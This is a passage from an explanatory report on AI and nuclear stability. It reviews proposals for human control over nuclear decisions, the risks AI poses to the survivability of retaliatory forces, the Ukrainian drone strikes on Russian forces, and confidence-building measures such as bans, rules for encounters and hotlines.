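| Russia | No clear official position, but the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces called replacing a human in this decision "currently impractical" in December 2024 |
| India | No clear official position, though retired military analysts have called for human oversight |
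| Israel, North Korea | No clear official position |

Pakistan accepted the wording at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the summit's non-binding Blueprint for Action. China attended but did not endorse it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which supports human judgement and control over the use of force but covers military AI in general.

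These commitments differ in scope. China and the United States addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 wording also covers actions that inform that decision, which could include interpreting satellite data or estimating a rival's intentions. Read strictly, the 2022 wording would address much of what worries Chernavskikh and Palayer. But Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh find that states have not fully spelled out which actions it covers.

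Wider agreement on human control has been difficult to reach. Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment with the other four nuclear weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States dropped the sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI after consulting allies. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that the principle would legitimize nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

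The NPT's review conferences are an obvious forum, but they exclude India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan also note that the conferences had not reached consensus since 2010. In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-armed states, submitted a paper on emerging technologies ahead of the 2026 conference. The group warned that design flaws and biased data in AI could lead to misinterpretation and nuclear use.

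Su, Chernavskikh and Wan consider "human in the loop" too narrow because it mainly addresses the final decision. They suggest it is popular because it fits a risk-reduction agenda that does not require nuclear-armed states to fundamentally change their forces or strategies. A state could satisfy the principle by having one person approve a recommendation that nobody has had time to examine.

### Training, cross-checking and red lines

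Chernavskikh and Palayer want operators to be trained to question AI-generated recommendations and militaries to cross-check information from several sources and systems. The earlier example shows why cross-checking could be valuable. In quiet times, one alarm meant a 1 per cent chance of attack. If a second, fully independent sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. If it gives no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Cross-checking doesn't work this way if both sensors feed the same faulty program.

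They also suggest requiring human authorization at several points before any nuclear use. Each authorization gives someone another chance to notice a mistake, but it also takes time. This remedy therefore suits France or India better than Russia or the United States, where launch on warning leaves little time for extra steps. According to Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh, states appear to be holding to launch-on-warning postures more firmly than before. The four hope that shared recognition of the danger of launching on AI-generated warnings could provide an opening for talks.

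Su, Chernavskikh and Wan propose two tiers of agreement between states. All nine nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle of human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most and agree on red lines for each. One possible rule, which is not the authors' own example, would forbid any AI-generated assessment from reaching a head of state without the sensor data behind it. National rules would cover related systems such as missile defence and underwater surveillance. The October 2025 report adds a possible red line, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might also have to cover platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

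The proposal has two practical advantages. States could start without first agreeing on a definition of AI, and they could update the specific rules as the technology changed while keeping the general principle.

The main weakness of red lines is that they are hard to verify. Adding AI to a weapon does not necessarily change how the weapon looks from outside, and no state will let a rival inspect its nuclear command software. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan accept this, and expect progress to come first from confidence-building measures and from testing standards among like-minded states. A government can still enforce red lines on its own forces without outside inspectors, and it has good reason to, since its own leaders would have to act on a false warning.

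## First-strike incentives and the survival of retaliatory forces

A leader with accurate warnings and time to check them could still have a reason to fire first, if waiting might mean losing the country's nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer make this their second argument. It concerns sensors and conventional weapons rather than advice to leaders, and it has four steps:

1. AI helps a state to find, track and hit its rival's nuclear forces, for example by guiding a conventional missile onto a mobile launcher.
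2. The rival starts to doubt that enough of its forces would survive an attack to retaliate.
3. In a crisis, the rival may therefore use nuclear weapons early, while it still has them.
4. The state with the better technology may meanwhile grow bolder and attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

A government that believes its launchers are visible has the same motive to act whether or not it is right. Secrecy makes a mistaken belief hard to correct. A navy can't prove that it is unable to follow its rival's submarines, and if it could follow them, it would not say so, because the rival would change its routes.

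The third step requires more than fear of losing the nuclear force. A weak state that fires first at a much stronger one will still suffer retaliation, so its leaders would also have to believe that an attack was close, or hope that a limited nuclear strike would end the war. Less drastic options include dispersing launchers, adopting launch on warning, and giving local commanders advance authority to fire (pre-delegation). Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that fear of AI-driven conventional warfare could push states towards the last two. Both make a force harder to disarm but increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

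The Soviet Union took steps toward automating nuclear retaliation without machine learning. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, its Perimeter system would try to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

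The fourth step is the weakest because a government that plans to disarm a nuclear power needs to be confident that it will succeed, whereas a mere possibility can be enough to cause fear.

### Attacks that look nuclear

Entanglement can lead an attacker to threaten nuclear forces without intending to. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of Russia's Iskander system, which launches short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. An enemy that destroyed Iskander launchers to protect its own troops would also destroy part of Russia's nuclear force. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and has used nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships.

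Cyber operations are harder still to interpret. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh describe a dialogue in which Chinese and US experts identified several dangers, including espionage inside nuclear command networks and attacks by third parties hoping to provoke a war. Espionage and sabotage both begin with a break-in, so a state that finds an intruder in its command network during a crisis may not know whether the intruder is there to gather information or to disable the network.

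Entanglement is much older than modern AI, but Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is especially likely to worsen it if both sides come to believe that attacks using these shared systems will work better. The attacker would then be more tempted to use them, and the defender would have more reason to assume the worst. Better target recognition could also help an attacker avoid nuclear forces, but only where they look different from conventional ones, and camera images can't show whether an Iskander missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

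Several governments had already said that a non-nuclear attack could lead to nuclear use. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh cite a 2017 French review that mentioned cyber and space incidents, a 2018 US review that covered "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and a 2022 North Korean law that allows pre-emptive nuclear use. A conventional or cyber attack that seemed to threaten the nuclear deterrent could therefore lead to nuclear use under policies that some states have published.

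### Large and small arsenals

Suppose an attacker has the same chance *d* of destroying each of *n* launchers, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *dⁿ*, which falls as the arsenal grows if *d* is less than 1.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 20 survives | Chance that none of 400 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | about one in a billion |
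| 99% | 82% | 2% |

At 95 per cent, the owner of 20 launchers has a 36 per cent chance of losing them all, and the attacker has a 64 per cent chance of leaving at least one that could destroy a city. Each side may find its own risk intolerable, so the attacker may have no intention of striking while the defender still fears that it will. The table also shows how much a small force could lose from a modest improvement in tracking.

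The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', and real launchers share weaknesses. They may receive orders over the same network, hide in the same kind of tunnel or give off the same heat. If there were a 5 per cent chance that one such weakness exposed the whole force, the chance of losing all 400 launchers would be at least 5 per cent, and building more of the same launcher would not reduce it. Keeping some weapons on submarines would help, because submarines have different weaknesses.

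Failures with a common cause can also hurt the attacker. If one program tracks every launcher, a single type of decoy that fools it could let many launchers survive.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, because even with AI an attacker would need a great deal of firepower to destroy submarines, silo fields and several air bases. Large and diverse arsenals should therefore stay relatively secure, but smaller and less diverse ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

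How vulnerable a nuclear force is depends on its rivals' capabilities as well as its size. North Korea is probably the most exposed of the three. It has little territory to hide launchers in, and its main adversary, the United States, has excellent satellites and a large stock of precise conventional weapons. India's force is also small, but Pakistan is far less able to find and destroy it than the United States would be.

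### Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

Chernavskikh and Palayer rely for their claim about survivability on Glaser's *The End of MAD?* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing an attack. Glaser concludes from the issue's articles that US prospects for "damage limitation" are "poor and declining". Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm they can do.

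Chernavskikh argues that MAD lasted through most of the cold war partly because submarines were fairly easy to hide, silos could be hardened, and missile defences did not work well against an enemy that kept adapting. The other reason he gives is that tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could destroy a society, so a country with a large arsenal could lose nearly all of it and still deter an attack. AI could make hiding harder, but it doesn't change how many weapons it takes to devastate a country.

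R. Sharma also argues that AI is unlikely to undermine deterrence in a 2025 *Countering WMD Journal* article, *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Deterrence? History Tells Us That's Unlikely*. The cold war record supports that view, since neither superpower gained a reliable disarming strike despite decades of intense competition. But history is a weaker guide if the new sensors remove one of the conditions that made their retaliatory forces survivable. Glaser's project was a response to recent research suggesting that damage limitation was becoming more feasible.

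Other analysts are more worried. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today partly because the attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are. AI could help find them. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, according to which AI and advanced sensors threaten US missile submarines, so the United States should build mobile land-based missiles. They also cite a 2018 Tsinghua University report that China and Russia increasingly fear the United States will learn to track such missiles. Each report describes a threat to the forces its own country relies on, and the US report recommends the type of missile whose vulnerability worries China and Russia.

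The evidence of better surveillance is strongest on land. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare French SPOT satellites from the late 1980s and early 1990s with the commercial company Planet's SkySats. The SPOT satellites cost $200 million to build and could show details of about 10 metres, while SkySats cost less than $5 million and show details of half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats could photograph a given place six times a day on average, and the company planned to raise this to as many as 30 times a day.

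Six passes a day produce a photograph about every four hours. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 160 kilometres away by the next one. With 30 passes, the gap falls to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometres, which shrinks the area to search by a factor of 25. Machine learning matters because people could not examine so many photographs quickly enough.

Horowitz points out that an attacker who found the launchers would still have to track them all at once across a large country, send their positions to its own forces, and hit them before they moved again, while the defender tried to hide them. Even an area with a 32-kilometre radius is far too large a target for a conventional missile, so the attacker would need continuous tracking by drones or other sensors, and a defender can shoot at drones.

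Navies are trying to use AI to detect submarines. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh mention Australian, British and US work from December 2023 on using AI to process sonar data and track Chinese submarines, and a reported Chinese plan for an "Underwater Great Wall" of sensors and uncrewed vehicles at chokepoints. Horowitz doubts that such systems will make the oceans transparent. Small underwater drones have limited power, they must stay quiet to avoid detection, and communicating underwater is difficult, so a drone might struggle to report the position of a submarine it found. Watching even the chokepoints would take so many sensors that navies would need advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

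The same technologies can protect nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran expect large constellations of small satellites to make warning and communications harder to destroy, and note that new technology offers new ways to deceive an attacker. Whether forces can stay hidden therefore depends on what both sides build. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about AI's overall effect on nuclear stability. For now, the case that new technology endangers retaliatory forces is stronger for a small force of land-based launchers than for submarines in the open ocean.

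Chernavskikh also argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. If he is right, small nuclear forces are more worrying, because the states most afraid of a disarming strike will also be the most willing to automate their warning systems.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

Chernavskikh and his colleagues support the argument with three real cases. AI's part in each is smaller or less certain than the event itself.

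Ukraine's drone strikes are the clearest example of a state without nuclear weapons damaging the nuclear forces of one that has them. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh report that Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. They describe the drones as AI-guided, with better target recognition and navigation. They cite a *Kyiv Post* report that Ukraine trained the AI at an aviation museum for Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack on several bomber bases.

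AI may well have helped some drones to recognize an aircraft or keep flying through jamming. The targets could be found without it, because large radars don't move and bombers parked in the open are visible in ordinary satellite photographs. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine got its drones within range by smuggling them into Russia on lorries. Neither SIPRI paper estimates how many of the strikes would have failed without AI. The attacks are good evidence that cheap conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces, but much weaker evidence that AI can find hidden ones.

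Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that losing nuclear forces does not automatically lead a country to use the rest, although Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. A country that had lost a large share of its only deterrent might have behaved differently.

Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a possible reason for nuclear use, and explicitly includes drones alongside aircraft and missiles. Chernavskikh and Palayer interpret this as a sign of concern about drone incursions during the war, and say several Ukrainian strikes underscored the change. But the two attacks on bomber bases they cite took place in March and June 2025, after Russia published the doctrine, so those attacks can't have caused the change, though earlier drone attacks could have contributed.

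The doctrine also covers drones in general, including remotely piloted ones. Another change concerns aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed one, which is how Russia sees Ukraine and its Western allies. The doctrine is evidence that drones and Western support worried Russia, but not much evidence about AI in particular.

China's nuclear build-up is the least direct case. Chernavskikh and Palayer tentatively link it to US conventional weapons, so AI matters mainly because China may expect it to improve those weapons. The Tsinghua report shows that Chinese scholars were discussing the threat by 2018, but not that the threat influenced the government's decision. China could also have built new missile silos because it was worried about US missile defences or wanted an arsenal closer in size to those of Russia and the United States.

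### A ban, rules for encounters and hotlines

Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh present their proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early step. No such system is thought to be in operation, so states would not have to give up anything they rely on. Extending the ban to platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons would stop a state from keeping a nuclear-capable drone by calling it conventional.

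One argument against the ban is that some uncrewed systems could improve stability. Horowitz notes that uncrewed aircraft or submarines able to stay out for months could make a small arsenal harder to destroy, which would reduce its owner's fear of a first strike, though he thinks most states would reject them for fear of losing control. A larger limitation is that the ban would do little about the counterforce problem, because the sensors and missiles that threaten launchers are mostly conventional. The four SIPRI researchers separately call for steps to ensure that uncrewed systems are not used against nuclear infrastructure, which would address that problem more directly.

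They doubt that states will accept blanket prohibitions on useful technology, so they also propose rules for how armed forces behave, modeled on two Soviet–US agreements. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules to stop warships and aircraft from colliding or harassing each other. The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covered, among other things, harmful interference with the other side's command-and-control networks, which makes it a useful precedent for entangled systems. A modern version might require underwater drones to stay a certain distance from missile submarines, or forbid cyber operations against early-warning satellites.

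In spring 2026, Horowitz published a similar proposal for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. Rules like these are best suited to accidents and misunderstandings. They would be harder to apply to submarines, because a navy that complained about being followed would reveal that it had noticed. They also would not restrain a state that had decided to attack.

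Hotlines could help a government explain an incident before its rival draws the wrong conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to add a link for cyber incidents. Su, Wan, Saalman and Chernavskikh suggest bilateral lines for military operations involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. In the March 2025 paper, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan also suggest joint data centres and centres for reducing the risk from AI incidents. A call would be too slow to explain a BrahMos missile already in flight, so in South Asia a hotline would be most useful for giving notice of a test or stopping a second round of strikes. The rival also has to believe the caller, and an attacker has a strong incentive to claim that an attack was an accident.

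### Why AI limits are hard to verify

Arms control has usually depended on things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missiles and silos, but AI often leaves nothing to count. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan point out that even if inspectors knew a system used AI, they would struggle to establish how far the software had influenced the system's behaviour, at what stage, and what the human operators had done. The researchers consider the necessary access to nuclear weapons "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes".

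Software adds a further difficulty because its owner can change it after the inspectors leave. Even a day later, an update could remove the requirement that a person approve a drone's attacks. A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would therefore be easiest to verify if it covered all uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles, since inspectors can check for a cockpit more easily than they can check code. That version would also prohibit remotely controlled vehicles, which would make it harder to negotiate.

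Rules for encounters avoid part of the problem, because a navy can often measure how close a drone came to its ship without knowing what software steered it. China would have no comparable way to measure whether a US program can identify Chinese launchers, because the program's performance depends on data and sensors that the United States keeps secret.

The October 2025 report suggests that nuclear-armed states could voluntarily publish declarations on how they use AI. In November 2024, the leaders of China and the United States issued a statement on human control. Neither country had published such a declaration almost a year later, when RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, released *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The paper described both countries as still opaque about AI's role in nuclear command.
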